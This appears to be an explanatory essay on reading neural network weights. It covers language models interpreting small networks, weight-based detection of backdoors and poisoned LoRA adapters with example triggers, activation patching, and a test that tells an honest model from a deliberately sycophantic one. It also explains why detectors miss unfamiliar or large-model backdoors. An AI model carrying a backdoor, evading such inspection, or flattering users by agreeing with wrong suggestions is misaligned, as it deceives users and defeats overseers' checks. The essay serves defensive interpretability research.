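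## Can a language model read another network's weights?

So far, people have read the weights themselves, or at least decided which matrices to multiply and what the results meant. A neural network could learn to do this instead. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't simply train one network to turn another network's weights into an interpretation. Much of the earlier work of this kind aimed to recover simpler facts, such as a network's training settings or its accuracy.

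The obvious obstacle is a lack of training examples. Each example has to pair a network's weights with the correct interpretation, and nobody knows the correct interpretation of an ordinary language model.

### Translating weights back into code

One way round this is to write the interpretation first. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, converts a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. For example, this simplified program outputs the previous token at each position:

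match = select(positions, positions, key = query − 1)

output = aggregate(match, tokens)

The first line finds the position just before the current one, and the second copies the token from that position. On "c a t", the third position outputs "a". Without any training, the compiler builds a previous-token head, an attention head whose QK circuit implements the first line and whose OV circuit implements the second.

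Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated a large set of RASP programs, compiled them into transformers, and trained a model to translate the weights back into code. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote computed the same function as the original. The second figure is more important because there are often several ways to write the same function.

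The weights Tracr produces are much easier to read than trained ones. Tracr normally gives each variable in the program its own dimensions of the residual stream, so the variables don't overlap and there are no interference weights. The decompiler shows that a network can learn a compiler's conventions from examples, but training follows no such conventions.

### Learning to multiply by someone else's weights

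In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used small trained transformers as targets. Their reader had to predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input, so they could always check the answer.

The reader was Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. Each target network had one layer, two attention heads and an eight-dimensional residual stream, and sorted four-token texts into ten classes. Kabra and colleagues report that each target had about 2,000 weights. That count evidently leaves out the embeddings, since 1,000 tokens with eight numbers each would already take 8,000 weights.

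The reader received the weights as vectors rather than text. A learned layer converted each row of a weight matrix into a vector the same size as Qwen's token vectors, and another vector marked which matrix the row came from. The researchers kept generating new targets during training, so the reader couldn't succeed by memorising particular weights.

The language model first had to learn the dot product. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the same as guessing, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. Without the markers for the matrices, it never learned.

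Next, the researchers asked for the output of a whole MLP in one go:

output = h + W₂·GELU(W₁·h)

Here h is the stream vector and GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. Accuracy plateaued at 45% because of the h at the front of the formula. The MLP only adds to the stream, so its output still resembles its input, and a classifier that uses only h, without the MLP's weights, scores 45.1%. The reader had learned this shortcut and had never learned to use the weight matrices.

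Kabra and colleagues then split the work into five steps. In each step, the reader does one matrix multiplication, then ordinary code applies the nonlinear functions and normalisation and passes the result on. After training on progressively harder tasks, the reader was right 99.0% of the time on real transformers it had not seen. So the reader could access the weights, but it couldn't chain several operations in one forward pass.

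By the rule in the first section, this counts as running the target, because a particular input goes through its nonlinear steps. It also takes far more computation than a few lines of ordinary code, which would give the exact answer. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to calculate with another network's weights, but that skill doesn't automatically help with judging a network. When the team later trained a reader to spot tampering, which the next section covers, starting from the simulator's weight-reading layers gave worse results overall than starting afresh.

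The method would also be hard to scale. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in whole matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

### Models that describe how they have changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) avoid the size problem in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They fine-tune many copies of a model on material they have chosen, so they know the right description of each change. Then they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies give the right description when asked what it has learned. Finally, they attach the adapter to a fine-tuned copy that was not used to train it. In two early tests, models described hidden behaviours and summarised knowledge gained from fine-tuning.

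This method is dynamic inspection because the altered model runs, with the adapter attached, and answers questions about itself. Despite the method's name, nothing receives the weight differences as input. The adapter also works only on versions of the model it was made for, whereas Kabra and colleagues need no earlier version for comparison.

### Pasting the numbers into a prompt

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a general-purpose model could read weights without special training. The MIT team gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, the weights of small networks as text and asked what each network was for. They also had it repair networks and write new ones, and called all of this weight-space programming.

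Astra named the right game for each of four networks that played simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It was 99% confident about the Breakout network, which has 17,253 weights. It also identified whether three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles. In a third experiment, it named the training language of three small language models and found their copying heads.

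*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that these results come from two different activities. Astra worked directly from the printed numbers, without tools, only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights. It could hardly have read a large model's weights directly. In a later experiment, 13,586 weights took up about 36,000 tokens even in a compact format. At that rate, the smallest Llama 3 model would take up about 21 billion tokens.

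The game networks were easier to read than their size suggests. Each network received five inputs for every square of a 10 × 10 board, and the prompt said what each input stood for, such as the player, moving objects or obstacles. Each of those 500 inputs fed 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights were connected to a labelled input for a particular square.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned these weights into pictures with three lines of code. For each input, the code squares its 32 weights, adds them up and takes the square root. Large values show which squares in the game most affect the network. In Breakout, the player's weights form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and in Pac-Man the maze is visible. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from the pictures.

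Astra still had to do the equivalent of this without running any code, and it can apparently find pictures in other long lists of numbers too. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave it the raw colour values of a small image without its width or height. Astra correctly answered that it was probably a playing card, probably the jack of spades. Less powerful models can also read the game networks. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got the right answer for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from a model running on a laptop, although each took about an hour.

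The image generators' weights also revealed a lot about their output. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that the last layer connects hidden units directly to pixels, so its weights already look something like the shapes. Astra drew all three shapes as outlines, though the generators produce filled ones, so it had evidently picked up the edges.

### A replication with rules fixed in advance

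Takehi and colleagues released complete logs, but made only one to four attempts at most tasks and reported no controls. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks.

Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before sending Claude the first prompt. Only the final answer counted, so a correct name given as a runner-up got no credit. Every reading prompt about a game, a control task or an image generator allowed the answer "untrained", and Kundu included ten untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent a purpose for them. Claude called all ten untrained. Kundu also tested copies of networks with the hidden units reordered, which doesn't change the function a network computes.

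For the games, Kundu used real Atari titles instead of simplified boards. These networks received the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial layout, so a heat map wouldn't show a paddle or a maze. All four had the same number of inputs and the same 18 possible actions. The prompt didn't list any games to choose from. Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts:

| Game | Correct | What Claude relied on |
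|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | Every action that includes "up" has a large positive bias, and the player's job is to cross a road |
| Pong | 5 of 5 | The bytes with the largest weights matched a memory map it remembered |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | The same |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | It found the bytes with the largest weights, but no map it remembered fitted them |

The memory maps come from published research that lists which byte holds which object's position. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Kundu compared the bytes Claude singled out with the sizes of their weights and found an almost exact match. Claude therefore found the important inputs by reading the weights and recalled what those inputs meant. When it had nothing relevant to recall, as with Ms. Pac-Man, it couldn't name the game from the weights alone.

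Claude also named the game in six of eight attempts on the reordered copies. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Claude looked mainly at the size of each input's weights and at what the output layer favoured, and reordering the hidden units changes neither.

### When the shape gives the answer

Kundu's next experiment shows how easily a reader can make a mistake without noticing. Four networks had learned standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft. These tasks have different numbers of inputs and actions, which would reveal the task a network had learned, so Kundu padded every network to eight inputs and four actions, with the extra inputs always set to zero.

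Eight inputs and four actions is the format of LunarLander, the landing task. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained networks, usually because of the format alone. It noticed contrary evidence but explained it away. For example, the padding in the pole-balancing network made pairs of actions behave alike, and Claude interpreted these as the lander's side engines.

Kundu then changed the format to ten inputs and five actions. The new format happened to match a lesser-known benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. Without the reordered copies, Claude was right in 7 of 20 attempts with the first format and 6 of 20 with the second.

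Yet the file contained the information. During training, the change to a weight on an input is proportional to that input's value, so if the input is always zero, its weights keep their random starting values. With the second format, Claude named the right task in all seven attempts where it mentioned padding or unused inputs, and in none of the other 21. In one successful attempt, it recognised the rows that training hadn't changed, counted six inputs in use and identified Acrobot, a task about swinging up a two-part pendulum.

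A similar deduction worked for MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One input had weights of up to 17, while the other inputs' weights were at most 0.8. Claude reasoned that an input needs such large weights only if its values are tiny, which fits the car's speed, since it never exceeds 0.07. Claude inferred this from the weights, but it also had to know MountainCar's speed limit.

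### Copying heads and the language that was always English

Claude did best when the question was about structure. Kundu trained three small language models, one each on Python code, English, and Japanese written in the Latin alphabet. Each model had four layers, with six attention heads per layer. Kundu removed the embeddings, the unembedding and the final normalisation from each, leaving about 7.1 million weights with no link to any character. Claude could use Python to analyse these weights.

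The task was to find the induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them. Kundu determined the right answers by running the complete models on repeated random characters and measuring where each head attended. One head in each model clearly behaved as an induction head.

Claude found that head in all 15 attempts. It also named some weaker heads in the Python and English models, but every head it named scored higher on Kundu's measurements than every head it left out.

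The prompt didn't suggest a method, but each time Claude used essentially the approach of Elhage and colleagues. Claude had no embeddings at either end, so it had to adapt the approach, and it worked out from the weights which directions in the stream carried tokens and which carried positions.

Claude's knowledge of the standard account may also have misled it. The strongest previous-token head in the Python model was in the third layer, and Claude missed it because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. Maier points out that Astra, also using the method of Elhage and colleagues, had identified the copying heads exactly in all three of the original study's models.

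When Kundu asked what language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts. Claude had relevant evidence, because it had estimated how many directions each model seemed to use for different characters. It found roughly 75 to 100 in the Python model and 26 to 38 in the other two. But it found a reason to conclude English from every estimate and never considered Japanese.

Astra did better here. It named the right language in all six attempts, two for each model, while always giving the same answer would have been right only twice. Maier reports that Astra's stated confidence was only 48% to 62%, with three languages to choose from. If Astra had guessed at random for each model and repeated that guess on the second attempt, it would have had a 1 in 27 chance of getting all six right. The result is suggestive, but different models, different networks and Kundu's open-ended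 question could all help explain why Claude failed.

### What counted as running the network

A reader with Python could write a program to run the network, so Kundu needed a precise rule against this. For the language models, Claude could do any calculation on the weights themselves, including multiplying matrices, but could not pass anything, even random numbers, through the network or any single layer. Kundu checked the code from all 15 sessions for violations. An automatic search flagged 24 pieces of code, but all were comparisons with random matrices, which the rule allowed.

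A later experiment with a network that played Go had a slightly looser rule. Passing a board position through one layer and its ReLU was a violation, but multiplying a few hand-made inputs by one layer's weights, without the ReLU, was only a minor breach. This distinction is close to the one in the first section, which was based on the nonlinear steps. Kundu found no breaches of either kind.

The copying heads are the clearest case of a language model succeeding at static inspection. Claude ran nothing, the answers were measurable, and it could not have inferred them from the file format because all three models had the same one.

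### Moving the labels

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same version of Claude on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, this time without tools. The prompt listed every weight as text and specified which input channels were red, green and blue, but not what the outputs meant.

Claude recognised with about 90% confidence that two networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs. Part of its evidence was real. CIFAR-10 has ten classes in a standard order, with vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at 2 to 7, and the weights of the output layer separate the same two groups.

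Ahmed then reordered the outputs, moving the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing the network's accuracy. Claude found the group of four at its new positions, so it was reading the numbers. But it claimed that the groups matched the standard order and named the classes accordingly. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted, describing the outputs for cars and trucks, for instance, as deer and horses.

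In another control, Ahmed shuffled the values inside each weight array, which destroyed whatever the network had learned. Claude correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, and its confidence fell to 45%. But it didn't detect that the weights were scrambled, and it still offered CIFAR-10 as its best guess, which it said was partly because the dataset is so common.

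The most striking error involved a network that sorted satellite images into six types of land cover, such as trees, water and roads, with 99.57% accuracy. Claude said with 70% confidence that the network classified photographs of animals. It had correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of trees.

Claude was much better at working out details of training. Some networks contain running averages that start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each training step. After three steps, a channel that hardly varies has an average near 0.9³ = 0.729. Claude correctly inferred from values like these that two of the satellite networks had trained for only about three steps.

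Claude also deduced that a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters had received only grey images, although the prompt described the input as colour. If the red, green and blue channels are identical, their weights receive identical updates, so the differences between them never change. Under the usual settings, each first-layer weight in these networks starts between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so no difference can exceed 2/√27, or about 0.385. Claude found no differences above that limit. Its conclusion was correct, but the evidence didn't prove it, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit. Claude then wrongly identified the dataset as MNIST, a far better-known set of handwritten digits.

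Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets rather than tracing how a signal travels through the network. In several answers, Claude said it had skipped most of the middle layers. But the evidence is thin, because most of the tests, including those on the reordered and shuffled networks, ran only once, and no second person checked the scores. Following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may also be too much for any reader. Ahmed suggests repeating the tests with Python to show whether the arithmetic was the problem.

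### What successful edits show

A successful repair doesn't necessarily show that a model understood the network, because Claude often replaced what it was supposed to fix. Kundu gave it a MountainCar network that always pushed right and never reached the top. Claude diagnosed this correctly, and each of its five attempted edits raised the success rate from zero to at least 99.9%. But in four of them it disconnected the learned units and put in a well-known rule, which is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. In all five of its edits to a failing LunarLander network, it similarly put in a standard landing program. Writing a network from scratch is even weaker evidence that a model can read trained weights. Toumbourou (2026) found in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* that such networks resemble the hand-crafted designs used before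 deep learning. In the best-known edit, Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly, but Astra could run the model on practice problems first. Claude achieved a slightly larger gain on the same model with a different change, made at the output, so a better score doesn't confirm any particular account of what was wrong inside.

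### Analysis and recall

Whether these models analyse weights or recall familiar setups depends on the question. One way to tell is to change only the weights and see if the answer changes. Willison confirmed that the prompts for Takehi and colleagues' four games were identical apart from the weights, so Astra's four different answers must have come from the weights. Claude's answer also depended on the weights when it found the vehicle group in its new place. But the weights made no difference when Claude answered "English" for three different models.

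Recalling a method is also different from recalling an answer. Claude probably knew from published research how to find induction heads, as a human expert would, but it still had to apply the method to weights it had never seen, and the measurements confirmed the result. For CIFAR-10, Claude recalled the class order itself, so its answer was wrong once Ahmed changed the order.

Most of the failures came when Claude had to say what a structure meant in the outside world. Some of that information isn't in the file. For example, the middle layers of Kundu's language models don't record which direction stands for the letter "e", so a reader would have to infer the language from indirect clues such as the number of characters. Ahmed's satellite network, by contrast, takes pixels with known colours and positions as inputs, so someone who could follow the whole computation might recognise an overhead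 view of a forest. Claude didn't recognise it, and nobody has yet given Claude or Astra the same network with tools.

This limits how far an inspector could rely on such a reader. Recall helps most with networks that resemble famous ones, and a network with hidden behavior may not resemble any. The reader's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether it is right. On the Atari games, Claude's confidence averaged 71% when it was right and 23% when it was wrong, but on the control tasks whose format matched LunarLander, it averaged about 82% when it was wrong, no lower than when it was right.

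## Can weights reveal hidden behaviour before anyone triggers it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. If a user adds a wrong guess to the question, the model normally ignores it. But if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the guess, because someone put examples of this into its training data.

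A tester who looks at the model's answers will find the backdoor only if a test includes the trigger. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. But the weights must contain whatever makes the model respond to the phrase, even if no one ever types it. This is probably the strongest practical argument for static inspection. The inspector only needs to find out whether someone has tampered with the model, which doesn't require explaining the whole model.

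### Predicting accuracy from averages

Simple statistics of a network's weights can reveal some facts about the network. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four datasets, with widely varying training settings. Each classifier had 4,970 weights in four layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated the mean, variance, extremes and quartiles, separately for the weights and the biases. A second model learned to predict each network's accuracy from its 56 resulting numbers.

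The predictions accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.984) among classifiers for greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Using all 4,970 weights instead of the 56 statistics lowered this slightly to 97.0%. The predictors could also rank networks trained on datasets that were not used to train the predictors.

The task was easier than these figures make it look, because the networks differed so much. The best one was only 56% accurate, and the most common accuracy was around 10%, the same as guessing. Much of the task was therefore probably recognising networks whose training had failed. Still, the experiment started a line of research that treats trained networks as data, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews.

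### What a backdoor classifier looks at

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used a similar approach to find backdoors, also known as trojans. They started with a collection of clean and backdoored models that shared an architecture, and trained a classifier to tell them apart:

1. If all the models began as copies of one pretrained model, subtract its weights from each of them. This leaves only what later training changed. Then rescale each array of weights to a standard spread.
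2. Find the 25 arrays that best separate clean from backdoored models. Within those, find the 1,000 individual weights that do so best.
3. Learn a coefficient for each of these weights. To judge a new model, multiply its weights by the coefficients, add up the results and convert the total to a probability.

This works badly on networks that started from different random weights, because the fifth neuron in one does not correspond to the fifth neuron in another. For these networks, the researchers sorted the numbers in each array from smallest to largest, which gives the same list whatever order the neurons are in.

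A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On one set of image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, sorting the weights raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87, and on another from 0.44 to 0.90. On models that shared a starting point, sorting usually made the results slightly worse, because it discards each weight's original position.

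Huster and colleagues tried to detect backdoors in image classifiers from the size of their weights, without looking for a trigger. Average weight size separated clean from backdoored models no better than chance, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to something small. A detector that received the size of each weight array separately was right 64% of the time, but the researchers had no good explanation for why it worked.

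### The TrojAI competitions

Many of these models came from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In each round, organisers trained clean and backdoored models for some task, gave part of the collection to competing teams, and tested their detectors on the rest. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, also describe a detector from another team that summarised each layer with averages, sizes and singular values. The AUROCs on four rounds were:

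| Task | Huster and colleagues | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images (round 13) | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning (round 14) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Answering questions (round 15) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning (round 16) | 0.89 | 0.95 |

In round 13, the test models had different triggers from the training models. The best method scored 0.93 by running each model and searching for an input that set off the backdoor. But a weight classifier can still work when the trigger is new. In a smaller experiment, Huster and colleagues trained their classifier on models with one kind of image trigger and tested it on models with another. With sorting, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

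Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, but it performs much worse on large, complex ones. Large models are more likely to have weights they don't need for their main job, so many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. Reese and colleagues warn that the drop in performance could have another cause, because larger models also have more features to compare and so require more example models. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 example models to train a good classifier, which is a lot if each one is a large language model.

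It isn't always obvious what counts as a false alarm, because models that nobody has tampered with sometimes learn bad shortcuts on their own, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one.

### Training on harmless faults

A detector that learns from known backdoors may miss new kinds. Kabra and colleagues, who had taught a language model to simulate tiny transformers from their weights, trained another reader to detect backdoors without showing it any examples of them. They trained it on about 4,400 transformers, some healthy and others with deliberate but harmless faults, such as dead neurons, added noise or oversized attention weights. The reader learned to answer 17 fixed questions about them, including "Does this model have dead neurons?"

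The researchers then tested it on 100 new models, half of them backdoored. It answered 13 of the questions about each model, and suspicious answers raised that model's score. For one backdoored model, it answered that the attention layer's value and output weights were large, that one pathway through them was strong, and that the model had learned a shortcut for a particular input.

The reader's AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs on one type of attack. It was 0.81 on a mixture of four types, including two designed to be hard to detect, and ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 on the separate types. A hand-made statistic did better on one type, at 0.93, but scored only 0.52 and 0.45 on two others. The reader is therefore a safer choice when the type of attack is unknown.

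Its training did include some hints. In one of the harmless faults, a certain token pushed the model towards a certain answer wherever it appeared, much as a backdoor does.

### One real backdoor in 21 alarms

On the attack type with an AUROC of 0.93, the reader could detect 94% of the backdoored models, with false alarms on 20% of the clean ones. Half the models in that test had backdoors, but the proportion would presumably be far smaller on a site for sharing models.

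Suppose one in 100 models is backdoored. Among 100 models, the reader would flag the backdoored one 94% of the time, and it would also flag 20% of the 99 clean ones, or about 20. Only about one of the roughly 21 flagged models would be backdoored, and someone who rejected them all would discard a fifth of the clean models.

The other 79 models would pass, and only about one in 1,300 models that pass would have a backdoor, compared with one in 100 before the check. The reader could therefore help people choose which models to examine more closely, if it worked this well on models of a realistic size.

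### Poisoned adapters

Much of the 2026 research is about LoRA adapters, small additions to a model's weights that people share on sites such as Hugging Face. An adapter contains only the change to the model, so an inspector can examine that change without subtracting the original model's weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used SVD to break down an adapter's changes to the four attention matrices in one late layer. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response. For example, if a change has strengths of 8, 1 and 1 in three directions, the strongest accounts for 80% of the total, compared with 40% if the strengths are 4, 3 and 3. The researchers calculated five such statistics for each matrix and trained a classifier on 400 clean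 and 100 poisoned adapters.

They did this for three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights. For each model, the classifier correctly sorted all 100 test adapters. But the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the poisoned training adapters, "cf" and "Important update:".

No single statistic seems to reveal backdoors in every case. The overall size of the change was the weakest of the five statistics here, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple size statistics alone perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

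Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested what happens with unfamiliar attacks. They used a large collection of adapters introduced with an earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024), which feeds the raw weight changes into a neural network. Each time, they trained the detectors on three kinds of attack and tested them on a fourth. The average AUROCs for adapters to a 7-billion-weight Llama model were:

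| Detector | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|
| Spectral statistics from one layer | 0.47 |
| *PEFTGuard*, limited to 24 hours of training | 0.84 |
| Z-PEFT | 0.94 |

The first detector uses the approach of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, apparently in a simpler form with five statistics instead of 20. Unfamiliarity with the attacks can't be the only reason it failed, and its statistics evidently didn't suit these adapters. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same single attack, it still scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on at least three of the four attacks.

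Z-PEFT does better by calculating separate statistics for every attention head in every layer, but in a broader test it scored only 0.64 on one unfamiliar attack. When the researchers left out one method of making adapters and then tested on it, Z-PEFT scored 0.26, which means it usually rated the clean adapters as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. A user would also have to choose the suspicion score above which to flag an adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues set that threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test, which nobody would know in practice.

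### Reading the trigger and the effect

These detectors all produce a score, which doesn't show what the backdoor does, but the weights sometimes reveal more. In the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied, the trigger could make the model write "HACKED". For one model, they compared the strongest direction of the adapter's weight change with the vocabulary. A form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but it was usually missing from the top 20 when only 1% were.

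Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead. It subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models.

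Suppose one token scores 20, where clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Another scores 9, where they average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The second is more suspicious because it is four standard deviations above normal, while the first is only half of one above. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Across two small language models, the method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method never runs the suspect model, but it runs the base model once to measure what each layer normally receives.

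Even identifying the trigger doesn't explain how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The changes to those weights contain a trace of the trigger, but the model doesn't need those changes to respond to it. Kabra and colleagues similarly describe their reader as detecting statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism.

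Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied a model that writes code. A trigger made the code send its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script compared the model's weights with those of the original and listed the most affected tokens on one page. One row showed that where the model was about to write "test", fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid", which had not happened in any of 22 clean models. (By the rule in the first section, this isn't purely static, because the script passes single tokens through the last MLP.)

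A language model then read the page and a description of what the fine-tuning was for. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly every time, but it also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. If one model in 100 had such a backdoor, more than a quarter of the models it flagged would have one. When the description said the new address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47, whereas a detector that gives only a score can't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones.

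The method did much worse on other backdoors, finding none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address and none of the 48 in LoRA adapters. A short rule-based script that read the same page did about as well as the language model.

Bulut's most awkward result for static inspection came from a check that runs the models but takes little compute. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Given this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tester doesn't know the trigger, so the backdoor must have slightly changed the probabilities even when the trigger was absent. Testers may therefore be able to detect a backdoor without the trigger if they examine probabilities instead of only reading the answers.

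### Larger language models

Khilar's successes were on models with a few hundred million weights. Bulut's main model had 270 million, and a small repeat with 1 billion found all 9 backdoors with no false alarms among 27 clean models. The evidence on larger models comes mostly from adapters, and it is mixed. Khilar cites a study in which a weight-based detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. But Z-PEFT scored above 0.99 for models with 7 and 13 billion weights when it had trained on the same kinds of attack. Adapter backdoors in models of this size can therefore be detected when the attacks are familiar, but nobody has shown that these detectors work reliably on new ones.

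An inspection that finds no backdoor can't rule one out. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient inspection, even with access to all the weights.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. Most methods that work on language models also depend on a trusted earlier version, or on an adapter that is already separate from the model. If a hidden behaviour formed while a company was training a new model from scratch, an outside inspector would have no clean version to subtract from its weights and probably no similar models with known backdoors to learn from.

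## What does running the model add, and what does it miss?

An inspector who has no clean version of a model for comparison can still run the model. Most possible inputs are nonsense, and the weight file doesn't show which ones are likely, but running the model on text people actually send does. Runs also show which parts of the model are active together, which helps researchers tell a working connection from an interference weight.

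Running the model also shows how much each attention head attends to each token. The scores from the head's QK circuit can't show this individually, because a token's share of attention depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text. Suppose one of ten tokens scores 4 and the other nine score 0. The head gives the token that scores 4 86% of its attention. If the text gains another token that scores 7, that share falls to 5%, although the weights still give the original token a score of 4.

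Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can also mislead, partly because earlier layers have already moved information between positions. A head that attends to "crown" may be reading information that an earlier head copied there from "princess".

A causal test is probably the most valuable thing that running the model adds, because large weights or a striking attention pattern can only suggest that an attention head produces an answer.

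### Patching one run into another

Where ablation removes a part of the network, activation patching replaces the part's output with the output it gave on a different text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a refined version of patching to study how the smallest GPT-2 decides which of two names comes next. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save every activation. The right answer is "Mary". Record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and suppose it is 3.
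2. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and run the model again. The right answer is now "John", and the same difference is, say, −3.
3. Run the changed sentence once more, but overwrite one attention head's output at the last word with the output saved in step 1. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Suppose the difference rises from −3 to −1.2. The head has restored 1.8 of the 6 points, or 30%.
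5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the model's 144 heads.

A head with a high score carries information about which name the sentence repeats. A head that only signals that a name should come next does the same thing in both sentences, so it scores zero even if the model can't do the task without it. The choice of the second sentence therefore determines what the experiment can detect.

The refined version, path patching, changes only what one part of the model passes to another. Wang and colleagues used it to find a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others move this information to the last word, where it steers later heads away from "John". Those later heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name.

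### Which of two models flatters the user

Kundu made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of inspection, as part of the replication that also covered Atari games and copying heads. The task was to identify which of two models is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with whatever the user suggests.

Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, on multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and capital cities. Every prompt included a hesitant suggestion from the user. In each pair, an honest model learned to give the correct answer and a sycophantic model learned to give the suggested one, using the same questions in the same order. On 462 test questions, the sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the honest models agreed with a wrong suggestion 16–23% of the time.

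Claude Opus 5.5 received the layer weights of both models, labelled X and Y at random, and could analyse them with Python. It also received the embedding matrix and the vocabulary, which were the same for both models because Kundu had frozen the embeddings during fine-tuning. It had to identify the sycophantic model and say where in the network the two differed. In six sessions it could not run either model. In six others it could run either model on up to 15 texts it wrote, and see the attention patterns but not the answers.

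Kundu had set a test for the location in advance. To pass, the head Claude named had to give the user's suggestion at least twice as much attention in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and at least 10 percentage points more, on 200 prompts that Claude never saw.

| | Weights alone | With attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right model | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Average confidence | 72% | 87% |
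| Layers of the heads it named (0 to 17) | 16 and 17 | 11 and 12 |
| Named head passed the attention test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

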